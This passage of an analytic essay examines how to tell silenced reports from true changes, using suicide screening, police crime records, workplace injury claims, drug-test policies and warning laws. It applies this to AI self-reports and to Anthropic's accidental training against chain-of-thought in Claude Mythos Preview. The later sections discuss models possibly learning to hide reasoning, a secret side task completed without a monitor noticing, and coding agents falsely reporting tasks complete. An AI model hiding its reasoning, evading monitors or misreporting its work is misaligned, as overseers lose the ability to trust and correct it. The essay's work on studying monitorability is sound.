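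Plisiecki and colleagues also asked models to answer as a typical person would, and they call the difference between these answers and the models' own the *self/human gap*. In an earlier round with 41 models, the quarter with the lowest A scores endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when simulating a person. The quarter with the highest scores barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.58.

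The gap rules out the explanation that these models score low because they cannot produce descriptions of distress, but it does not show that they are hiding any. A soldier's answers on an official form and an anonymous one are both about that soldier, whereas here one answer is about the model and the other is about somebody else. A calm person asked to guess how a typical person would answer would produce the same gap, and so would a novelist who writes convincingly about despair.

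The gap already averaged 0.09 before post-training. Afterwards, its correlation with A strengthened from −0.45 to −0.86, which the researchers interpret as training turning a loose tendency into a rule. But the gap is the simulated person's score minus the model's own, so a low A score automatically widens it. The researchers acknowledge this problem for the earlier round and rely on the actual scores there. Those scores show that reticent models treat questions about themselves differently, but not which answer is accurate.

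### When everyone gives the same true answer

Even honest reports carry no information when everyone is in the same state. If all 50 companies really trained every soldier, 50 reports of 100% are correct, but there was no uncertainty for them to remove. Likewise, if no current language model can feel distress, uniform denial is correct. Entropy is calculated from the answers alone, so it cannot distinguish these cases from pooling.

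The Army's reports are suspicious because outside evidence shows that full compliance was impossible. The Scottish patients' reports could be compared with automatic monitors. Neither AI study has a similar check for inner states. The differences between developers are good evidence that training affects what models say about themselves, but they don't show which developer's models are right. Asking one model the same question 40 times doesn't help either, because a fact that doesn't change between conversations should get the same answer each time.

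Bunching is easier to interpret when an AI system reports on something that varies and others can check. If a coding agent describes 1,000 tasks as complete and its logs show that 100 failed, 100 of those reports are known to be false. To check reports about inner states, researchers would first need to find conditions under which the state should differ, then test whether the answers differ too. Some experiments have begun to do this by reducing trained denial and measuring whether accuracy improves.

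## Checking reports against outcomes and independent records

An auditor can sometimes find out later what was true. A clinic can look up which patients went on to attempt suicide, and an inspector can compare a police force's crime records with the calls it received. A weakening link between reports and such facts is the most direct sign of a damaged channel, but some obvious ways of measuring that link are misleading.

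In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 people have a condition. Suppose that within a year 20% of them go into hospital, as do 1% of the others. The table shows what an auditor would find before the policy, after the policy has silenced people as in that example, and after a real recovery that leaves only 20 people with the condition and doesn't change how anyone reports.

| | Before | After silence | After recovery |
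|---|---|---|---|
| Yes answers | 125 | 29 | 65 |
| Hospital admissions | 29 | 29 | 14 |
| Share of admissions that followed a yes | 57% | 14% | 27% |
| Admission rate after a yes | 13.2% | 14.1% | 5.7% |
| Admission rate after a no | 1.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

Many studies report the share of outcomes, such as admissions, that followed a yes. This measures sensitivity to the outcome rather than to the condition. The share falls sharply when people hide the condition, but it also halves when they recover, because a larger share of the remaining admissions involves people who never had it. The admission rate after a yes barely changes when people hide the condition, so an auditor watching for a drop in that rate would miss the problem. The admission rate after a no nearly doubles if people are hiding the condition and falls slightly if they have recovered.

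When a report uses a scale with several answers, the auditor can plot the outcome rate for each answer to get a simple *calibration curve*. If people with serious symptoms start choosing the mildest answer, the outcome rate for that answer rises.

Even before the policy, 43% of admissions followed an answer of no, although four in five people with the condition had answered yes. A large share of bad outcomes after denials therefore does not by itself show that people were concealing anything.

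### What people had said before a suicide

McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies of 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. They estimate that 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment, compared with 14% of everyone else. That 41% is a pooled figure, and the share in individual studies ranged from 0 to 97%.

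Patients may not express suicidal thoughts simply because nobody asked, which is different from denying them. In Sweden, *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* found any mention of suicidality in only 24% of patients' records from the two years before their suicides, but many patients had no assessment of suicide risk. Joseph Obegi's review of 22 studies looked specifically at denial and, according to Psychiatric News, found that roughly half of the people who died by suicide and 30% of those who attempted it had denied suicidal thoughts in the preceding week or month.

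McHugh and colleagues found that reported suicidal thoughts had a sensitivity for later suicide of only 22% outside psychiatric settings, against 46% within them. Patients outside psychiatry may have a higher threshold for saying yes, rather than hiding more from a family doctor than from a psychiatrist. The false-alarm rate was also lower outside psychiatry, at 4% against 19%, and suicidal thoughts were about as strongly associated with later suicide in both settings.

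Many clinics use the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression form. Item 9 asks how often in the past two weeks the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* followed 391,492 patients of the US Veterans Health Administration for up to two years:

| Answer to item 9 | Patients | Suicides | Suicides per 100,000 person-years |
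|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 342,964 | 222 | 44 |
| Several days | 30,834 | 46 | 101 |
| More than half the days | 8,798 | 19 | 147 |
| Nearly every day | 8,896 | 23 | 176 |

The suicide rate rises fourfold from the top of the table to the bottom, so the answers clearly carry information. The answer "not at all" preceded 72% of the suicides. That figure should be compared with 88%, the share expected if the answers were worthless, because 88% of all patients answered "not at all".

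Some of these veterans may have answered truthfully and become suicidal months later. A shorter interval reduces this problem but leaves fewer deaths to count. Of the 31 veterans who died within 30 days of their latest form, 19 (61%) had answered "not at all".

Studies of adolescents give very different figures. *Adolescents Who Do Not Endorse Risk via the Patient Health Questionnaire* (Flores, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) covers 691 adolescents with a history of depression who harmed themselves or died by suicide within 30 days of answering item 9. Of these, 29% had answered "not at all". In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9* (Tsui, Ruiz and colleagues, 2024), the figure was 67.9% among 549 adolescents who attempted suicide within a year. This doesn't show that the second group was less candid, because the groups were selected differently and the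 second group's attempts could come much later. The second group came from routine screening of 130,028 adolescents, only about one in twenty of whom reported any of the thoughts item 9 asks about.

Flores and colleagues also found a pattern that fits learned silence. Adolescents with a mental health diagnosis who had previously been inpatients had twice the odds of answering "not at all" in the 30 days before harming themselves. They may have known from experience that a yes could lead to another hospital stay. But people whose crises come on suddenly may also be more likely to have been in hospital, and they could honestly answer no a few days before a crisis.

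### Answers that contradict each other

An auditor can sometimes detect a wrong answer without waiting for an outcome. If a patient says yes when asked "Have you ever tried to kill yourself?" and no at a later visit, one of the answers must be wrong.

Ros, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure*, searched for such reversals in more than 22,000 screenings at a children's hospital. Patients who had disclosed an attempt answered the question again about 500 times, and on 140 of those occasions (28%) they denied it. Their charts showed three kinds of case:

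- In 26, the first answer had been the mistake, for example because the patient had planned an attempt but not made one.
- In 40, staff assessed the patient anyway, often because they knew of a psychiatric history.
- In 74, the patient received no further assessment of suicide risk.

The hospital already had the earlier "yes" on record in all 74 cases, so a computer could have flagged the contradiction. But the hospital's procedure called for an assessment only after a positive answer at the current visit, or if a clinician was worried.

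Some of the 74 denials may have been correct. Staff had not assessed 35 of these patients after the first yes either. Where staff had checked the first yes, about a quarter of the later denials turned out to be correct. At that rate, about nine of the 35 denials would also be correct.

The reversals also don't show why patients changed their answers. An unpleasant assessment at the first visit can't explain the denials of the 35 patients who never had one. The reason for the visit may have mattered more, since 69 of the 74 denials came at visits for a medical complaint, compared with 46 of the original disclosures. A teenager who has come in with a broken arm may not want to discuss the subject again.

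Contradictions can also appear within a single questionnaire. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When next asked for their most extreme thought, 46 of them (14%) chose "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should kill myself". They gave both answers within minutes, so forgetting cannot explain the contradiction, but some may have had these thoughts without considering them serious.

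This test misses anyone who denies the fact every time. A harsher policy could reduce contradictions, because people who never disclose an attempt have no disclosure to retract. Auditors should therefore track the number of first disclosures as well as the share that patients later retract.

### Police records and the victim survey

A crime enters police records in England and Wales only if a victim tells the police and an officer records it. The Crime Survey for England and Wales avoids both steps by asking households about crimes they have experienced. ONS, the UK's national statistics office, considers the survey a better guide than police records to long-term trends in the crimes it covers, because changes in reporting or recording do not affect it.

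Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) explains how to examine the recording step separately. The survey also asks victims whether they told the police, which gives

recording ratio = crimes the police recorded / crimes victims say they reported

If victims reported 1,000 burglaries and the police recorded 800, the ratio is 0.8. A fall to 0.7 would suggest that officers were recording less of what victims told them, because the ratio doesn't depend on the amount of crime or on victims' reluctance to report it. The comparison works only for offences that both sources cover. Police records include crimes against businesses and tourists, for example, which the survey does not cover, so ONS compares a subset of offences.

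By 2014, confidence in police crime figures had collapsed. James Patrick, an officer in London's Metropolitan Police, had said it was common knowledge in every force that the figures were massaged. In January that year, the UK Statistics Authority ruled that recorded crime figures no longer met the standard for official statistics, according to The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*.

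The police inspectorate then examined over 8,000 reports made to the police. HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording* estimated that forces failed to record 19% of crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was higher for violent offences (33%) and sexual offences (26%), according to Public Sector Executive. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 decisions to cancel a crime record and judged 664 wrong, including more than 200 that concerned rapes. An audit that started from the crimes still on record would have missed both kinds of error.

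The inspection gave clearer evidence of how much information was missing than of why it was missing. The Independent reports that HMIC found no evidence of a systematic attempt to hide the scale of crime. Pressure to keep the figures low could cause such losses, but so could overwork or a poor understanding of the recording rules.

Police records and the survey have also moved in opposite directions, with recorded violence rising while the survey showed it falling. Better recording can cause this, in which case the divergence is a sign that the reporting channel is recovering. Better recording is less likely to explain a rise in burglary, which the police had recorded relatively well all along. When recorded burglary rose without a matching rise in the survey, ONS suggested that the survey might be slow to pick up short-term changes, so a mismatch can also come from an error in the independent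 record.

### Injury logs and compensation claims

Auditors can similarly compare an employer's injury log with workers' compensation claims. Suppose the log lists 60 injuries, workers have filed 50 claims, and 30 injuries appear in both. The log contains 30 of the 50 claimed injuries, so its estimated sensitivity is 60%. If that rate applies to all injuries, there were 60/0.6 = 100, and 20 appear in neither source.

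This estimate assumes that injuries with claims are no more likely than others to be in the log. Fear undermines that assumption, because a worker who hides an injury from the employer will probably not file a claim that the employer would hear about. If frightened workers had hidden 70 injuries rather than 20 from both sources, the log's true sensitivity would be only 40%, but neither list would change.

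Clerical errors have the opposite effect on the estimate. If misspelled names cause an auditor to miss five of the 30 matches, the log appears to contain only half of the claimed injuries. The two sources may also define an injury differently, since a compensation scheme can exclude minor injuries that belong in the log. The auditor should resolve these differences before treating a gap as evidence that workers are not reporting injuries.

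### Checking only the alarming reports

Verification bias can make a badly damaged channel look perfect. In the earlier example, an auditor who checks only the yes answers given after the policy finds 20 cases, all of which the person had reported, so sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 20%.

Checking some of the no answers helps only if the auditor weights the results. Suppose the auditor also checks a random tenth of the 971 no answers and finds eight hidden cases. Simply adding them to the other 20 gives a sensitivity of 20/28, or 71%, still far too high. Each hidden case represents about ten, so the sensitivity should be calculated as 20/(20 + 80), or 20%. Because this estimate rests on only eight hidden cases, its 95% range is wide, from about 12% to 36%. Even so, 97 extra checks are enough to show that most cases are going unreported.

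The sample has to be random, or the auditor at least has to know each person's chance of selection. If staff check only the denials that seem suspicious, they will find more cases per check, but the auditor can't estimate how many cases each one represents.

US veterans' health data show that how often suicidal thoughts are recorded before a suicide can depend on who is selected for assessment. Since 2018 the Veterans Health Administration has required a full evaluation after a positive suicide screen. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* (Saulnier, Bagge and colleagues, 2025) examined 269,374 of these evaluations. Clinicians had recorded suicidal thoughts in 89% of the evaluations that preceded a suicide within 30 days. By contrast, only 28% of veterans' suicides had followed any answer to item 9 other than "not at all".

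The evaluation may draw out more than a questionnaire does, and the time window was shorter. But many of the veterans who denied suicidal thoughts at screening would never have had an evaluation, so their deaths could not lower the 89% figure. Some were evaluated anyway, because mental health clinicians may carry out the evaluation routinely. Clinicians also recorded suicidal thoughts in 67% of the evaluations that were not followed by a suicide within 30 days.

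### Help that prevents the outcome

A good response to honest reports can make them look like false alarms. If the clinic in the first table now treated everybody who says yes and so prevented half of their hospital admissions, the admission rate after a yes would fall from 13.2% to 6.6%, and the share of admissions that followed a yes would fall from 57% to 40%, even though nobody had become less candid. The admission rate after a no would stay at 1.4%, which is another reason to watch it.

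Health systems act on answers to item 9. *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes a planned randomised trial in three of them. Adults could enter the trial if they reported the thoughts item 9 asks about on more than half the days or nearly every day. If the outreach worked, patients who received it would make fewer attempts, so their answers would appear less predictive. Auditors can instead measure how well the answers predict attempts in the comparison group, whose members gave the same answers but received usual care.

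### Outcomes that are too rare

Suicide is so rare that even a very large health system may not notice a serious loss of candour. If half of the veterans who reported any suicidal thoughts on item 9 had answered "not at all" instead, the suicide rate among those who gave that answer would have risen by 12%, from 44 to 49 per 100,000 person-years. With so few deaths, chance alone could make the rate differ by up to about 18% between two such periods, so even nearly 400,000 patients would not be enough to detect the change reliably.

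The share of suicides that followed a yes would have dropped from 28% to 14%, a noticeable drop. But it would have dropped to about 16% if those same veterans had recovered and their risk had fallen to that of the patients who answered "not at all". This share changes more than the other measures but can't be used to distinguish silence from recovery, and the measure that can be used for that hardly changes.

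Auditors can combine several years of data or use a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts. They can also ask a sample of people the question in a way that is safer to answer, as the Army did with its anonymous surveys. Waiting for deaths is a poor way to monitor a policy change because the harm has happened by the time the figures arrive.

### Automated checkers that accuse honest reporters

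Organisations that use AI agents may receive too many reports for people to check, so they may have another AI model check them. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested how well language models judge a reporter when given an independent record.

The models read about a game with two options, one worth a point and the other worth nothing. A source reports the result of each round. After round 4, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. If the reports suddenly flip, either the payouts swapped and the source is honest, or the payouts stayed the same and the source is lying. More reports can't show which happened, just as a falling count of yes answers could mean either recovery or silence.

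Nik Khah then added one verified record, which showed the actual result of a round beside what the source had said. In this game, once a source starts lying, it lies every time, so a match proves it is honest and a mismatch proves it is lying. The models had to answer with a single letter. Each row of the table covers 64 versions of the game, in four different wordings.

| Model | Lying source caught | Honest source cleared, payouts unchanged | Honest source cleared, payouts swapped |
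|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 93–94% | 84% | 76% |
| Qwen 72B | 100% | 62% | 42% |
| Llama 70B | 99.6% | 74% | 52% |

Qwen 72B called an honest source a liar 38% of the time even though the payouts had not changed and the record agreed with the report. It answered correctly every time in that situation when the prompt stated that the source was honest, so it could understand the question. Irrelevant details also affected the verdict. Qwen 72B's accuracy in that situation was 35 percentage points lower when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, while Llama did worse when a different letter stood for "honest".

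The 38% is the most reliable of the high error rates. Nik Khah had set rules in advance for discarding unreliable results, and a strict reading excludes both of Llama's figures for honest sources and Qwen 72B's figure for swapped payouts. The models tested were also open models from 2024 that had no chance to reason before answering. Newer systems may do much better, but a developer should measure their error rates before relying on them.

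Suppose a checker with Qwen 72B's error rates checks 1,000 reporters, 50 of whom are lying. It flags all 50 liars but also 361 of the 950 honest reporters, so only 12% of those it flags are lying. Everyone it clears is honest, so it could safely reduce the number of cases that need attention, but a person should review each flagged case before anyone acts on it. Without that review, reporters who could stay silent would have a good reason to do so.

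An auditor who knows the checker's error rates can correct the total with the formula used for the garment workers' answers, but only while those rates stay the same. With 411 accusations, the correction gives (0.411 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 5% lying, the true rate. If a change in the format of the records raises the false-accusation rate to 45%, the same correction gives 16%. The auditor would conclude that lying had tripled, although the reporters' behavior had not changed.

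Ordinary software can compare two numbers without this problem. A language model is more useful when the report and the record are both free text, such as a coding agent's summary and its activity log. Developers who use one as a checker should test it on reports they know to be honest as well as on false ones, because a test with only false reports would have given Qwen 72B a perfect score. Experiments that score AI confessions against known behaviour can supply both kinds of report.

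## What happens to reports when the policy changes

An observer who knows when an organisation changed its credibility policy can check whether reports changed at the same time. A gradual trend has many possible causes, such as better equipment, new staff or healthier patients. Few of these would cause a sudden drop in the month that managers began disciplining people for what they reported.

### Separating the policy from other causes

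Suppose a hospital starts disciplining staff in January for the errors they report. Over the previous year, the number of reports had fallen by two a month, from 120 to 98. The hospital receives 76 in January, and the number then keeps falling by two a month. The monthly average drops from 109 in the year before the change to 65 in the year after, but some of that drop would have happened without the change.

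An *interrupted time series* extends the earlier trend past the date of the change and compares it with the actual counts. A common version is

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × D(t) + d × (t − T) × D(t)

Y(t) is the number of reports in month t, T is the month of the change, and D(t) is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The starting level is a, the trend before the change is b, the jump at the change is c, and the change in trend is d. In the example, reports in January are 20 below the 96 that the old trend predicts, and the trend stays the same, so c is −20 and d is zero. A monthly count near 100 varies by about 10 in either direction by chance, so an observer needs many months of data before and after the change.

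Something else that happened in January could also have caused the jump. Suppose the hospital switched to a slower reporting form that month. A *difference-in-differences* comparison would use a second hospital that adopted the form but did not start disciplining anyone:

| | Monthly average before | Monthly average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital that began disciplining staff | 109 | 65 | −44 |
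| Comparison hospital | 89 | 57 | −32 |
| Difference | | | −12 |

The comparison hospital's change estimates what would have happened at the first hospital without the discipline. On this estimate, the discipline accounts for 12 of the 20 monthly reports lost in the sudden drop, and the new form accounts for the other 8. This assumes that reports at the two hospitals would otherwise have changed in parallel. An observer can check whether they did so before January, but not whether they would have continued to. Managers may also have started the discipline because of an unusually bad month, in which case reports would probably have fallen the next month anyway.

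Even if the estimate of −12 is sound, staff may have made fewer errors or just reported fewer. Comparing reports with errors that nobody can hide, like comparing sprains with deaths in a factory, helps distinguish these explanations. Without the discipline, the hospital would have averaged 77 reports, so the policy reduced reports by about 16%. If the errors that nobody can hide also fell by about 16% relative to the second hospital, that would be evidence that the channel has not degraded.

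### Policies meant to encourage reports

*Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports* (Koike, Ito and colleagues, 2022) covers a Japanese teaching hospital with more than 1,400 beds from April 2004 to March 2020. The hospital told frontline staff it would not blame them over incident reports. It also trained all staff every year, gave reporters positive feedback, published a monthly newsletter encouraging reporting, and kept improving its electronic form. The researchers analysed 96,332 reports and compared the number per worker across three periods.

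The number of near misses and harmless incidents reported per worker rose between the first period, which ended in 2007, and the second. Reports of incidents that harmed a patient enough to need treatment rose only between the second period and the third. Reports of deaths, permanent damage or a need for intensive care showed no reliable change. Koike and colleagues interpret this as staff first getting into the habit of reporting and later overcoming their fear of reporting harm.

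The stable number of severe incidents is some evidence for their view. If care had simply become more dangerous, severe incidents should have increased too, although they are rare enough that a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. Some of the other increases may have had different causes. The researchers divided reports by the number of staff, so treating more patients per worker would also have raised the rate. The hospital also encouraged workers from different professions to report the same incident, so one event could count more than once.

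None of this isolates the effect of the promise not to blame people, because the hospital had four other measures with the same aim, the data begin with the electronic system, and there is no comparison hospital. Koike and colleagues also chose the boundaries between periods by looking at when reports had increased, which made a difference between the periods almost certain. Their abstract and methods section give dates for the second boundary that are a year apart. An interrupted time series has to use the date of the policy change, because a date chosen to match a rise in reports will always make the policy appear to have worked.

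Danish aviation is a more informative case, because reporters lost their protection and later regained it. According to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007), freedom of information rules forced the agency in 1997 to reveal the contents of incident reports. Airlines complained, and in 1998 the agency received half as many reports as in 1996. Parliament changed the law in 2001. The new law made reporting compulsory, protected pilots and air traffic controllers who reported from penalties and disclosure, and made it an offence to break their confidentiality, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

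Danish figures from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, cover the two years from August 2001. Flight reports rose by more than 75% compared with the old system. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. A new category for air traffic reports brought in a substantial number of events of a type nobody had reported before, so there is no earlier count to compare them with.

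Two changes in opposite directions are less likely to be a coincidence than one. If the reports had followed the number of incidents, flying would have had to become much safer around 1997 and much more dangerous after 2001. But the 2001 law changed several things at once. Making reports compulsory could have raised the count even among pilots who had never feared punishment, and the authority replaced the old flight report with a new one. The increase may also have been only a partial recovery. If flight reports had halved by 1998 and stayed at that level until the law changed, a 75% rise would have brought them back to about 88% of their 1996 level.

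In the Netherlands, by contrast, a prosecution may have reduced reporting. In 1998 an airliner abandoned its take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when the pilots saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The aviation journalist Julian Moxon reports that Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, blamed the prosecution for a 50% drop in reporting. If Eurocontrol was right, the trial deterred people from reporting even though it ended without punishment.

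According to Dekker and Laursen, reporting systems generally receive far more reports after they become confidential, and far fewer or none when courts threaten to expose reporters. People are most likely to write about dramatic changes, so the typical effect may be smaller.

### Drug tests after accidents

The best attempt to distinguish a drop in injuries from a drop in reporting comes from a large American retail chain. In 2004 the chain began drug-testing every worker who reported an accident and dismissing those who tested positive. Managers hoped to reduce injuries by discouraging drug use, but workers could also avoid the test by not reporting an injury such as a sprained wrist.

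*Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* (Morantz and Mas, 2008) examines a company that introduced the tests gradually. Seventeen districts adopted them on different dates between late 2004 and early 2006, while 27 others did not. The study covered five years and controlled for fixed differences between districts, changes common to all districts, and hours worked. Workers' compensation claims fell by about 12% in the districts with testing, relative to the others.

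Morantz and Mas then divided the reports by severity. These figures leave out injuries that develop gradually, such as carpal tunnel syndrome:

| Type of report | Change after testing began |
|---|---|
| First aid only | −18% |
| Medical treatment but no lost work | −14% |
| Lost work | −6% (could be chance) |

Minor injuries are easier to hide, so we would expect this order if workers were staying silent about injuries. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate for lost-work claims is too imprecise to rule out a fall of 15%. When Morantz and Mas include gradual injuries, lost-work claims fall by 16% and claims for medical treatment alone by 15%, so the difference between those two disappears.

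The drop in compensation claims for gradual injuries is better evidence that workers were not reporting injuries. These claims fell by 35%, against 13% for other injuries. The company had formally exempted gradual injuries from testing, but it told supervisors to test when in doubt, and many workers may not have known about the exemption. Workers can easily hide a gradual injury or blame it on something outside work. Safer habits are a less convincing explanation for the drop, because they should only slowly reduce injuries that take months or years to develop. If workers had understood the exemption, they would also have had a reason to describe more of their injuries as gradual, which would have raised the number of these claims.

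The results for cuts were mixed. Morantz and Mas expected cuts to be hard to hide, since other people can see the blood. First-aid reports of cuts rose by 19% while other first-aid reports fell by 27%, which is consistent with workers not reporting injuries they could hide. But among injuries that needed medical treatment without lost work, reports of cuts fell slightly more than the rest (16% against 14%). Workers with a cut may have asked for a bandage instead of a doctor, since the policy applied to injuries that needed medical attention. That would move cuts from one category to the other without anyone hiding them.

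There is also evidence against underreporting. If drug users were hiding the injuries they could hide, the cuts that were still reported should have led to more positive tests than other injuries did. Morantz and Mas found no such difference. They also acknowledge that drug users may be especially prone to minor injuries that are easy to hide. If so, testing could reduce those injuries most by changing how people behave, even if reporting stayed the same.

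Claims fell more among full-time workers than part-time workers, and more among men than women. Full-time workers had more to lose from dismissal, and Morantz and Mas suspect that more of the men used drugs. Either group could have responded by avoiding drugs, taking more care or not reporting injuries, so these differences do not help distinguish between the explanations.

Comparing the months just before and after testing began would have exaggerated the effect, because claims were about 14% higher in the 20 weeks before testing than earlier. Morantz and Mas suggest that managers had begun logging injuries more diligently as the policy approached. They also gave randomly chosen districts false starting dates 1,000 times, and fewer than 1% of these trials produced a fall in claims as large as the real one. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall fall, though the trials cannot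 show what caused it.

Fewer reports might not mean less information. Some compensation claims are fraudulent, and if testing mainly discouraged those, it reduced false alarms. The company had no data on fraud. Comparing these claims with workers' ordinary health insurance claims could have helped, because people who hid a real injury from the company might still have gone to a doctor and said it was unrelated to work. Morantz and Mas describe their evidence of underreporting as circumstantial. The large fall in reports of gradual injuries makes some underreporting likely, but the study doesn't show how much of the 12% it explains.

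### Laws that require therapists to warn

In the late 1960s Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told his psychologist that he wanted to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that therapists must protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, for instance by warning the potential victim. Many other states adopted similar rules. The rule rightly requires therapists to act on serious threats, but it also gives patients a reason not to mention them.

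*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (Edwards, 2011) compared homicide rates between 1981 and 2003 in states that adopted warning laws at different times. Laws that required a warning were associated with about 5% more homicides, while laws that only permitted one had no reliable effect. The published version, *Doing Their Duty* (2014), reports the same 5% estimate.

Edwards ran several checks on this result. The effect was around 7 percentage points larger for killings by someone the victim knew, which a therapist could most easily have warned about. Homicides did not rise in the years before a law took effect. Manslaughter, car theft, larceny and robbery showed no consistent change, so the laws were probably not just following a general rise in crime. Laws made by courts and laws made by legislatures had similar effects, although legislatures are more likely to act in response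 to crime.

Edwards measured homicides, which the reports were supposed to prevent, and had no count of the threats that patients disclosed. Patients might have stopped mentioning violent thoughts or stayed away from therapy. Therapists might also have refused to treat patients who seemed dangerous, which would leave people untreated even if patients were still willing to talk. Edwards says the study cannot show which of these happened. In surveys Edwards cites, 25% of therapists in the 1970s said patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and 60% in 1993 said patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information. But therapists had a reason to emphasise the harm, because the laws made them liable.

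The effect is also surprisingly large. Edwards cites a British estimate that people with recent contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, killings by this group would have had to rise by half to increase the total by 5%. People who avoided treatment because of the law could account for some of the increase, so the figure is possible, but it would require a strong response to a rule that many patients may never have heard of.

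Studies of gun laws also give reason for caution. In 1997 Lott and Mustard made the same kind of comparison between states and found that laws making it easier to carry a concealed gun reduced crime. *Estimating the Effect of US Concealed Carry Laws on Homicide* (2024) recounts that other researchers soon disagreed and later studies with longer records found strong evidence of an overall increase. One known weakness of such comparisons is that the standard calculation also uses states that already have a law as a comparison group for later adopters, which distorts the estimate if the law's effect grows over time. Edwards found somewhat larger effects after the first two years, though the difference could be due to chance.

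A follow-up study could count disclosures directly by comparing how often therapists recorded threats from patients already in treatment before and after each law, in states with and without one. A drop would suggest that patients were disclosing fewer threats, not that therapists were turning patients away, because therapists had already accepted these patients.

### An accidental change in an AI system's training

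Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see what a model is doing. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can tell from this reasoning what the model did and why. Developers usually try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, because a model could then learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing its behavior.

The AI company Anthropic accidentally broke this rule while training a model called Claude Mythos Preview. During part of the training, software known as reward code scored the model's attempts at tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that a technical error gave this code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of those attempts. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.

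Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the model had become somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. The error counts as a change of policy here because, on those tasks, the model's account of its own thinking could affect its reward. It is far harder to interpret than the drug tests because Anthropic had almost none of what Morantz and Mas had to work with.

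The first thing missing is a baseline, a measurement of how openly the same model reasoned before the error could affect it. Researchers could compare the model before and after post-training, as in the questionnaire study of distress, but post-training changes many other things, so the error, which occurred in 8% of attempts, would account for only a small part of the difference.

Anthropic also lacked an unaffected model for comparison. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most natural models to compare with Mythos Preview. If all three had become equally guarded, comparing them would have shown no difference. An older model might have been trained without the error, but it would also have had different training data and weaker abilities.

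The available tests also did not measure openness closely enough. In one, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among attempts with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from roughly 0% for earlier models to 3.8%, which Anthropic considered a modest but notable improvement in the model's control over what it writes. The error may have contributed, but a more capable model might have improved anyway. In another test, researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. That is good evidence against a secret code in the wording, but a model that left out an awkward fact would still pass.

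Detecting a small effect would require a very large test. Suppose a model without the error omitted an important fact from its reasoning in 20% of cases, and a model with the error did so in 22%. Researchers would need about 6,500 cases from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to know which fact had influenced the model in every case, because a fact missing from the reasoning might have played no part.

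The AI safety organisation Redwood Research criticises the company for letting this happen more than once, in a piece titled *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning.) Redwood points to a separate error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an earlier model, Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently because the company hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood argues that such mistakes could be catastrophic with more powerful systems, but it praises Anthropic for disclosing them and notes that the company's safety case doesn't rely much on written reasoning.

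Redwood Research estimates that a few hours' work would have been enough to notice the larger error. A random sample of 100 inputs to the reward code would have included about eight with reasoning that should not have been there, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 1 in 4,000. Checking that sample would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

It also proposes a direct test for pressure on the reasoning, in which developers would change only the reasoning in a sample of attempts and check whether the reward changed. Mistakenly giving the reward code access to the reasoning was harmless if the code ignored it, but encouraged concealment if the code gave lower scores to attempts that admitted a shortcut. Anthropic says that models trained to judge answers had access to the reasoning in some cases, so there was probably some pressure, but its direction and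 strength matter more than the figure of 8%.

A reader of Redwood Research's article suggested comparing the kinds of task that the error affected with those it did not. If Mythos Preview controlled its written reasoning better in office work than in programming, the error might be responsible. The two kinds of task may always have differed, so a difference-in-differences version would check whether the gap was wider than in a model from before the error. But habits that a model learns on one kind of task can spread to others, which would make programming a poor comparison group and cause the gap to understate the effect. Finding no gap would therefore not show that the error had no effect.

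The article's appendix, which Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote, includes a guess that Anthropic's models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but that these errors are not the main reason.

He suspects that the models do not distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers, so that rewarding acceptable answers also shapes the reasoning. Anthropic describes another indirect route. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of older models. Those models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model could therefore be guarded in its reasoning even if the reward code never had access to that reasoning.

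The cleanest comparison would be to retrain the model with the error fixed and everything else unchanged, then give both versions the same tests. That would be very expensive for a model of this size, but researchers can run the comparison more cheaply on smaller models by exposing the reasoning on purpose.

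## Training experiments on AI reports where the truth is known

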